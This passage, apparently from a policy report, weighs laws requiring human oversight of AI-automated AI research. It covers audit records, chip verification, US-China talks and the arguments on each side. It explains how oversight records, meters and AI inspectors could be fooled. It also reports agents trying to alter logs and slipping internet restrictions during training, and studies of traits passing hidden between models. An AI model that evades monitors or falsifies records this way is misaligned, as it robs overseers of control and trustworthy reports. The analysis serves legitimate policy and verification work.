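| Approval logs | Who signed off each change | Staff approve changes unread, or an agent uses an employee's account | Planted faults that a careful reviewer would catch |
| Staffing | Whether there were enough reviewers | The company counts engineers who spend their time on other work | Payroll, calendars and activity on company systems |
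| Interviews | Whether reviewers can explain what they approved | Managers coach staff or choose whom the inspectors meet | Inspectors choose the people and the changes at short notice |
| Time between proposal and merge | Whether anyone had time to read the change | Software holds every change for an hour before merging it | Records of when the reviewer opened the files |

These records can show that oversight was missing more reliably than they can show that it took place. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors had signed off the rejections, but the timing suggested that they had not read the files. An AI company that expected this check could make its reviewers wait before they clicked, whether or not they had read anything.

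Faking several records consistently is harder than faking one. If a company logs 20,000 approvals a week and has 100 reviewers working 40 hours each, the reviewers have an average of 12 minutes per change. If outside engineers need 45 minutes to review a typical change properly, the company's reviewers could have properly reviewed only about a quarter of the changes.

AI agents might also alter the logs, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July. As a partial safeguard, a company could send the regulator a short code calculated from the contents of each day's log, called a cryptographic fingerprint. The regulator couldn't read the log from the fingerprint, but any later change to the log would produce a different fingerprint. This wouldn't help if the entries were false from the start.

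IFP wants companies to publish how their research staffing is changing and how often people review or intervene in each type of task, but it opposes making this disclosure compulsory. An oversight law would have to give regulators at least confidential access to this information.

### Four ways to check how chips are used

Compute verification covers technical methods for checking how another party's AI chips are being used. IFP describes four.

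The simplest way to check compliance is to attach meters to a data centre's existing equipment. The meters measure things such as power draw, and software compares the pattern with those of known types of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. Serving customers usually produces a less regular pattern. The inspector learns roughly what kind of work is running, while the model and data stay private. But the operator could run pointless calculations to disguise the pattern, and identifying work reliably from meter readings is still a research problem. Inspectors would also struggle to distinguish an agent doing AI research from one writing software for a customer, because both involve running a finished model.

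Mechanisms inside the chips could provide more precise evidence. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with the key. The inspector then compares that signed fingerprint with the fingerprint of the agreed software. This can prove which program the chip loaded without revealing the data. Nvidia's Confidential Computing already does something similar, but IFP wants more robust versions. An owner with physical access might extract the key, and a rival country may not trust the chip's manufacturer.

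Chips could in principle block a large training run until a named reviewer had approved it with a physical security key. This would prove that someone had used the key, but not that the reviewer understood the run.

Spot checks repeat a small part of the work:

1. The operator records the code, the order of the training data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals.
2. The inspector chooses some intervals at random.
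3. A computer that both sides trust starts from one saved copy, repeats the work and checks that it produces the next copy.

The inspector only needs to learn whether the results match. If the operator had falsified 1% of the intervals, repeating 300 intervals chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false one, however long the run. But different chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation, so the check has to tolerate small differences, which a dishonest operator could exploit. Spot checks also cannot detect work that the operator never recorded.

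A trusted AI inspector is the only one of these methods that could examine evidence of human oversight directly. Both sides would agree on a model and a question, then run the model on a sealed computer. The model would read the other side's code, logs and review comments, give a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and wipe its memory. It might detect, for example, that reviewers' comments had nothing to do with the code they approved. Both sides would have to be sure that the model had no hidden loyalties and that nobody had planted text in the files to manipulate it. They would also be relying on an AI system to judge whether people had properly overseen other AI systems, and nobody could question it about its answer afterwards.

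IFP considers none of these methods mature. By some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and most of the promising technologies do not yet have working prototypes.

### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose combining six largely independent layers of checks, so that one can catch what another misses:

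1. security features built into chips
2. network taps that intercept data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure things such as power use, combined with repeating some of the declared work
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the first three layers until researchers solve several hard problems. The trusted computers used to repeat work, for example, need protection from tampering by either side. The other three layers need much less preparation, but their reliability depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they keep the secret.

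These last three layers are also the most useful for checking human oversight, because an engineer can reveal that nobody reads the agents' code, which a network tap can't detect.

The technical layers have to be very accurate at large sites. If sensors could be wrong by 10% at a data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the operator could hide work equivalent to that of 10,000 chips. In about 29 days, those chips would perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill.

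Even a complete set of layers would miss much automated research, because the scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. An agent could test a new training method on far fewer chips. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of any mechanism that can block work as well as check it.

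### Enforcement at home and between rivals

IFP thinks a government may already be able to enforce limits on its own companies through the threat of legal action. A regulator with subpoena powers can demand internal messages and question reviewers under oath. It can also penalise false records and protect whistleblowers. The law could treat a missing record as a breach in itself, so that companies would gain nothing by deleting records.

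The less likely a company is to get caught, the larger the penalty has to be. If skipping reviews would earn a company an extra $500 million and the regulator would catch it one time in five, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average.

A government can't subpoena a rival state's laboratory, and an employee there who reports a violation may be accused of treason. Arms control worked partly because inspectors could look for physical objects. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, checked that it was not shipping banned missiles. Inspectors checking human oversight of AI research may have to judge whether an engineer understood a piece of code, which is much harder than recognising a missile.

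IFP expects that, without better technology, a reliable international agreement would require large-scale inspections or the shutdown of data centres. Rivals can therefore check a complete halt more easily than a rule that lets research continue under human oversight. IFP warns that "pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing.

### Undeclared data centres

Inspectors can put meters only on data centres they know about. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to look for the others, using satellite images, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip sales.

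The largest sites would be the easiest to find. IFP cites a projection that a single training run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts of power by 2030. But at the speed assumed above, about 3,200 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would use about 5 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary industrial building.

Hidden sites also become more useful as training gets more efficient. IFP estimates that the computation needed for a given capability may be falling at least tenfold a year. If power use fell equally fast, and training a model took 5 gigawatts today, training an equally capable one could take 5 megawatts in three years.

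An agreement between the US and China would also have to cover other countries, because developers from both use chips abroad. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips in November, including through overseas data centres. The restrictions may slow Chinese developers but could also make verification harder by pushing them towards Chinese chips, which American sales records don't cover.

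### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They scheduled the next exchange for November.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

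According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

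The military pledge is a human oversight requirement between rivals, and it has the same weakness as an approval log. A record could show that an officer authorised an attack, but not whether the officer had accepted a machine's recommendation without checking it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

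The incident channel could produce practical results sooner. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would probably meet Triolo's threshold, but might not meet Chan's.

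It is unclear whether the separate round of talks scheduled for November took place. Neither country appears to have announced a method for verifying limits on AI research. IFP wants the two countries to use the dialogue to discuss which verification technologies they would accept and whether to inspect each other or use a third party. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

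### IFP's verification consortium

No organisation is currently responsible for ensuring that verification technology is ready when governments need it. IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to set goals and deadlines, fund research, provide test hardware and build a pilot data centre that outsiders can verify.

Its most useful proposal is a competition in which teams try to cheat each other. Each team would get a cluster using less than 1 megawatt, run real AI work on it and sign mock agreements about how to use the chips. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being detected or for proving that another team had broken one. This would expose weaknesses that a company testing its own device might miss or prefer not to find.

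A 1-megawatt cluster has fewer than 700 chips at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so a method that worked there might still fail at a frontier data centre. The competition would also provide little evidence about human oversight if the mock agreements covered only computing. The organisers could add a rule that people must review certain changes, then reward teams for faking the reviews or exposing the fakes.

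### Which duties regulators can check

The table applies these methods to the duties that lawmakers might impose. The middle column assumes that a regulator has legal access to the company's records and staff.

| Duty | Inside one country | Between rivals today |
|---|---|---|
| Review of individual changes | Records and sampled interviews can expose poor reviews | No |
| Approval before a large training run | Yes, by comparing approvals with the dates of runs | No, unless the developer allows intrusive inspections |
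| Monitoring with authority to stop | Yes, with surprise drills | No |
| Named responsible person | Yes | Only that someone holds the post |
| Waiting period before using a new model | Mostly, from deployment records | No |
| Cap on AI-led research | Weakly, because the company can relabel tasks | No |
| Ban on large training runs | Yes, at known sites | Only by shutting down known data centres, with a risk of hidden ones |

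Regulators cannot verify that a reviewer understood every change when approving it, or would have rejected a dangerous one. Audits can test reviewers' understanding of only a sample of changes, and only after approval. The 2024 red line against AI systems improving themselves without human approval is therefore far harder to enforce between countries than a limit on the size of training runs.

Within one country, lawmakers can make oversight rules easier to enforce by defining a breach as something an inspector can observe. A company could then break the law by losing its logs, failing a shutdown drill or letting staff approve changes they can't explain, even if nobody could prove what a reviewer was thinking.

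## The case for and against imposing human oversight

Even if regulators could enforce a human oversight requirement, it would be worth having only if it prevented more harm than it caused. Supporters point to flaws that pass between models, lost skills, competition and slow legislation. Opponents expect the requirement to delay benefits, help China, lead people to approve work without properly checking it, slow safety research and invite political favouritism. Some also doubt that AI will improve itself in the way supporters fear.

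### Inherited flaws and lost skills

One argument applies specifically to AI that builds AI:

1. An AI system that helps train its successor can pass on its flaws, including goals its makers did not intend.
2. The successor helps train the model after it, so a flaw that nobody notices can last for generations.
3. People who examine the work at each generation will catch some of these flaws.
4. The law should therefore require companies to have people examine it.

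Small risks add up over many generations of models. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that all its successors inherit. After 12 generations, there is a 46% chance that the latest model has such a flaw. If human review halved the risk at each generation, the chance would fall to 26%.

Flaws can also spread between models that work together, as Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) points out. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain notes that each model might redefine what makes a model "better", so later generations could end up very different from the first.

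The best reply to the argument from inherited flaws is that reviewers may be unable to see what one model passes to the next. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another copy of the original model on those lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards. Someone reading the numbers would have found nothing wrong. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different base models, so a company might prevent more flaws by using an unrelated model to generate its training data than by having people read the data. The argument therefore supports requiring tests of each new model as well as human review.

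A second argument for requiring oversight is that people lose research skills they stop using, and a company can't rebuild those skills in the middle of an emergency. Maintaining the skills costs money now and earns nothing until something goes wrong. Supporters conclude that companies won't keep enough people who can step in unless the law requires it.

However, a duty to approve an agent's work may preserve few of the skills needed to do that work. Aviation has had a similar problem with autopilots. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, because constant use of automation could weaken their ability to recover a plane in trouble. An oversight law could likewise require researchers to run some experiments without AI. The burden would be small if this covered only a small share of the work, but researchers might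 practise methods that their company no longer uses.

### Competition and the pauses of 2026

A company that has people oversee its automated research bears the whole delay itself, while everyone shares the benefit of safer research. Companies will therefore do less checking than they would all prefer, and a rule that binds all of them would leave them better off.

Suppose two companies could each gain $3 billion by automating their research without human checks, but each company that did so would cause $4 billion in expected harm, shared equally between the two. Whatever its rival does, each company gains a net $1 billion by dropping the checks. But if both drop them, each ends up $1 billion worse off than if both had kept them.

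Critics can reply that companies did slow down voluntarily in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September, one of its agents got around internet restrictions during a training run. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and evaluation in which its most capable models used tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

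These pauses weaken the claim that no company can hold back alone. But most followed incidents or warnings about the company's own models, when stopping also protected its reputation, and each company decided for itself when to resume. They provide little evidence that a company would maintain careful human review for years while its rivals dropped it. In February, Anthropic had already abandoned its pledge to pause alone, citing competition.

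### Legislating before the acceleration

If fully automated research compresses years of progress into months, legislators who start work on a law only then will finish too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

A law passed early may regulate the wrong thing. Dean Ball argued against government-written safety standards in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, and he also expected advanced AI to change what such standards could achieve and what people would want from them.

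Waiting could produce worse rules, though. Fist and colleagues fear that a political backlash against AI could lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects that after a serious AI incident, many legislators would know little about AI and the public might want to punish AI companies. Lawmakers could reduce both risks by setting the regulator's powers and the companies' basic duties now, while letting the regulator revise the technical standards.

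### Delayed benefits

Human oversight takes time, so requiring it could delay the new medicines and other benefits that more capable AI could bring. This would harm the people who would have benefited sooner. If AI would help develop a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year, and oversight delayed the drug by six weeks, about 11,500 more people would die.

But a six-week delay in AI research would not necessarily delay the drug by six weeks. Companies and scientists could keep using existing models while people reviewed the next one, and a new medicine would still have to go through clinical trials. Delay does the most harm where only a more capable model can remove the slowest step. The harm also depends heavily on the type of requirement. A two-week review is much easier to justify than a pause that lasts until Congress has funded a new department.

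### China and less careful developers

The argument about China also applies to any developer outside the law's reach:

1. An American requirement would slow the companies it covers.
2. Chinese companies, and less careful developers elsewhere, would continue at full speed.
3. They could then catch up with the leading American companies or overtake them.
4. The requirement would therefore leave the most powerful AI in less careful hands.

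Whether Chinese developers catch up depends on how much oversight slows American companies. Suppose the Chinese developers are eight months behind and keep up today's pace. If oversight made American companies 10% slower, Chinese developers would gain 1.2 months a year and need nearly seven years to catch up. If it made American companies 50% slower, they would catch up in 16 months. A modest requirement would therefore threaten the American lead less than a severe one, though Chinese developers could catch up sooner if they also sped up by automating their own research.

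Faster American AI research may also help China. Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing models from American companies. If so, better security would protect the American lead more reliably than faster research.

Representative Ro Khanna is seeking a treaty between the US and China. According to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he argues that Beijing doesn't want to lose control of AI either, and that self-improving AI is a greater risk to a closed society. He wants a verifiable ban, with monitoring of frontier laboratories. A shared interest would make a treaty easier to negotiate, but neither country can yet check whether people in the other's laboratories really oversee the research.

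### Empty approvals and slower safety research

Reviewers at companies that use AI heavily already approve many changes without comment. An oversight requirement could be worse than no requirement if the law treated those approvals as evidence of safety, because executives and the public might become less careful even though the checking had not improved.

This objection is strong against a law that requires only a reviewer's signature, but much weaker against one that makes companies test their reviewers with planted faults. Voluntary oversight can also be a formality, and outsiders are even less likely to find out when it is.

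Another objection is that an oversight requirement could make AI less safe. Safety research increasingly depends on the same automation, so slowing automated research would slow safety work too. In his November 2026 essay for Hyperdimensional, Ball points out that every frontier company relies on AI to monitor agents, strengthen its security and study how to make models safer.

The reply is that safety research needs to keep up with capabilities, which is easier if capabilities improve more slowly. If a requirement slowed both safety and capabilities research by 20%, companies would complete as much safety research before each new capability as they do today, and society would have more time to adapt. The requirement would do harm if it slowed safety research more than capabilities research, which could happen if, for example, every experiment on a misbehaving model needed special approval.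 Anthropic's August safety experiment used only short trials on single chips, so an approval requirement that covered only large training runs would not have affected it. A general exemption for safety research would be riskier because, as Ball notes, such research can also make models more capable.

### Political favouritism

Officials who can block one company's research can help its rivals. AI companies are valuable enough to tempt a government to do this, so an oversight requirement meant to limit these companies' power could increase the power of whoever is in office. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* describes the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence as a cabinet-level body, so the president would nominate its head.

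Supporters can answer that the White House already restricts particular companies. Congressman Ted Lieu cited its recent clampdowns on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic when he introduced his kill-switch bill, according to his office. He wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down dangerous models. A law could reduce favouritism by requiring approval criteria to be published, giving every company the same deadlines and allowing court appeals.

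Officials could still favour a company by handling its application first. Automatic approval after a fixed period would prevent them from delaying its rivals indefinitely, but it would let a dangerous project through if the regulator was short of staff.

### Doubts that AI will improve itself

In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls the idea that AI will "magically" start producing better and better AIs by itself "nonsense". He points out that self-improving programs, including ones that evolve solutions or learn by trial and error, have existed for decades. To improve itself repeatedly, an AI system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. If AI can't do these things, an intelligence explosion won't happen, and a law designed to prevent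 one would impose burdens without any benefit.

Some of the evidence supports him. An AI system called A-Evolve-Training spent four rounds trying to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters, but its test scores rose only modestly. Live Science also describes a September 2026 paper by scientists in China on how AI might build its own successors. The scientists acknowledge that developing and testing each new model could cost more than the improvement is worth. They would also need to know whether a system was becoming more capable or just learning to exploit the tests.

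The companies also benefit when people believe their progress is accelerating. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) calls an intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. He notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence in METR's study shortly before a share sale in which it sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Zittrain says anyone who claims a firm timetable strikes him as "deluded or selling something", but adds that some of the boldest predictions of 10 or 15 years ago have come true.

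The best reply to Bentley is that oversight can be worthwhile even if AI never becomes independent of people. Progress could still speed up considerably if researchers provided chips and real-world tests while AI did most of the other work. In Ball's least dramatic scenario for automated research, from February, noticeably better models appear every one or two months instead of every three or four. Human reviewers could also catch ordinary errors and sabotage whether or not the feedback loop started.

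Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 25 AI experts. All but two said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called it a "severe and urgent" risk. The survey was small, and experts who say an explosion "could" happen may still think it unlikely.

If Bentley is right, a long pause or a broad ban would sacrifice a lot to prevent something that would not have happened anyway. Lawmakers who are unsure whether Bentley is right should therefore prefer requirements that are useful either way, such as secure activity records and careful review of safety-critical changes.

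### Weak and strong recursion

In his November essay, Ball tries to separate the part of this debate that worries him from the part that doesn't. An oversight requirement would bind his employer, OpenAI, though he writes in a personal capacity.

Ball calls recursion weak when a technology helps people make better versions of it, and strong when the technology develops its successor on its own. As far as he knows, strong recursion has never happened. Even people, who pass on knowledge to their children, don't design better brains for them.

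Ball accepts METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic, but not of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specify those tasks. The research agents also need ever more chips, so the companies' budgets limit how far weak recursion can go.

Ball thinks even weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than ever before, and significantly increase the risks in fields such as cryptography and biomedicine. He therefore supports embedded evaluators, incident reports, strong security and audits. He also wants laws to keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact".

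He opposes banning the use of AI to make better AI. He thinks the abilities that create the risks could also produce new medicines and materials, and that safety research might become impossible without AI. OpenAI would benefit if automated AI research stayed legal, but it would also be subject to the audits and evaluators he supports.

### Could a statute draw the line?

Ball's categories describe two extremes, and companies are moving gradually from one towards the other. The Oxford researcher Kayla Blomquist told Live Science that there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. A law that simply banned strong recursion would leave the courts to decide when a company had reached it.

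The sponsors' descriptions don't settle this either. Representative Greg Casar says his bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", and Khanna wants to ban AI that people no longer train. At Anthropic, AI writes most of the code while people choose the goals. A court could decide that either description covers this arrangement, or that neither does. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks which configurations of AI development call for stronger safeguards. That question is easier to turn into a rule because it concerns how a company organises its research.

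Lawmakers could list decisions that people must make themselves, however much of the other work AI does. These might include choosing a new model's goals, starting a large training run, giving agents new permissions and switching off a monitor. The table applies this rule to four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Type of recursion | Legal under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes all the code for a training run that a researcher planned | Weak | Yes |
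| An agent plans the run, and a researcher studies the plan before approving it | Weak | Yes |
| An agent plans the run, and a researcher approves the plan unread | Weak on paper, strong in practice | No, but a breach is hard to prove |
| An agent plans and starts the run without asking anyone | Strong | No |

A statute could therefore protect ordinary AI-assisted research while forbidding companies to let AI agents launch their own successors. It would work less well when a researcher approves a plan without reading it, because inspectors would have to question the researcher about the plan to find out.

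Even a researcher who studies the plan may gradually lose control. As agents get better at research, people will depend more on the agents' explanations of their own proposals, and rejecting a proposal will get harder to justify. The law would need regular revision because a list of decisions that preserves human control in 2027 might not do so in 2029.

### Where the parties stand

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, they wanted the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to deliberately slow automated AI research. Someone can support developing that ability without wanting to use it yet.

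Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. On 30 November, Amodei followed with his principles for legislation and proposal for a legal waiting period. BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement* reports that OpenAI has also called for safety requirements and meaningful human control.

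Other companies are less enthusiastic. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the voluntary White House accord, but his company sells chips for AI research and could lose sales if that research slowed. Senator Elizabeth Warren suggests that Huang may continue to oppose meaningful regulation of his business (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

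The Trump administration prefers companies to police themselves. Trump considers the industry essential to global competition and the American stock market. His resistance to greater oversight has put him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, according to the Los Angeles Times. In March, the White House asked Congress to legislate on AI, but its priorities were protecting children, limiting electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use the technology.

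The bills' sponsors disagree about how much research should continue. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the kill-switch bill, says AI should keep advancing while people keep the ability to control it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to "hit the brakes". Khanna supports the pause proposed by Sanders and Casar, but describes his own target more narrowly as self-improving AI, which he says companies cannot yet build.

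In September, a group of heads of state outside the United States issued a joint statement titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, responded in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) by calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

American voters also want more caution. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. But people who support safety rules in general may not support a particular oversight requirement, especially one that delays products they want.

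Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, with 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, according to Wiblin. If they all voted together, they would need four more senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives to override a presidential veto. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that overriding a veto would be very difficult without another event as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. Narrower measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protections and kill switches may already have enough bipartisan support.

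### Alternatives to compulsory oversight

Lawmakers could also choose one of several other policies, or combine them with an oversight requirement.

| Policy | When it takes effect | Advantage over compulsory oversight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | When a company chooses | Companies can adopt and improve them quickly | Companies can also drop them |
| Liability | After harm occurs | Each company can choose the cheapest effective precautions | The damage may exceed what the company can pay |
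| Disclosure alone | With each report | It barely slows research | Nobody has to act on the information |
| Conditional pacing | When a trigger occurs | It avoids a slowdown until there is evidence of danger | The trigger may come too late |
| Full ban on advanced AI development | Immediately | Rivals can check a complete halt more easily | It gives up the benefits, including those for safety research |

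Liability is the only one of these policies that would make companies pay for the harm they cause. In an earlier proposal to the Senate, the Future of Life Institute recommended strict liability for developing the most advanced general-purpose systems, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. For somewhat less capable systems, it wanted courts to presume the developer was negligent unless the developer could prove otherwise.

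Liability works better for ordinary harms than for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If an accident caused $5 trillion in damage and the company responsible was worth $1.4 trillion, it could pay for at most 28% of the damage, so its shareholders would have too little reason to prevent the accident. Victims might also struggle to prove which of several generations of AI had introduced the flaw. For catastrophes, a duty to act beforehand is therefore more useful.

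Disclosure has more support in Congress. Republican Pat Harrigan is co-leading the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to track AI self-improvement. The tracking would give lawmakers better evidence for deciding whether to require oversight, but it would not require anyone to review an agent's work. As Ball argues, auditors would also need to check what companies disclose.

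Conditional pacing and compulsory oversight would work well together. The Institute for Progress wants companies to move resources away from dangerous research only after it crosses a threshold. Before then, a light oversight requirement could preserve the records and expertise that officials would need to decide whether a company had crossed the threshold, which would trigger the stronger response of pacing.

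A full ban would prevent a larger share of dangerous research than any other policy if countries could enforce it. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, wants to halt all frontier AI development so that Congress has time to write good legislation. The halt would also stop research that poses little danger, and the president could veto it.

The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has called for a narrower ban that would cover only fully autonomous self-improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they aren't doing this, so the ban should disrupt their work very little today, but it also would not improve their current research practices. The ban would start to matter when a company was close to handing its research over to AI, and by then the company would have a strong financial reason to argue that its system fell outside the definition.
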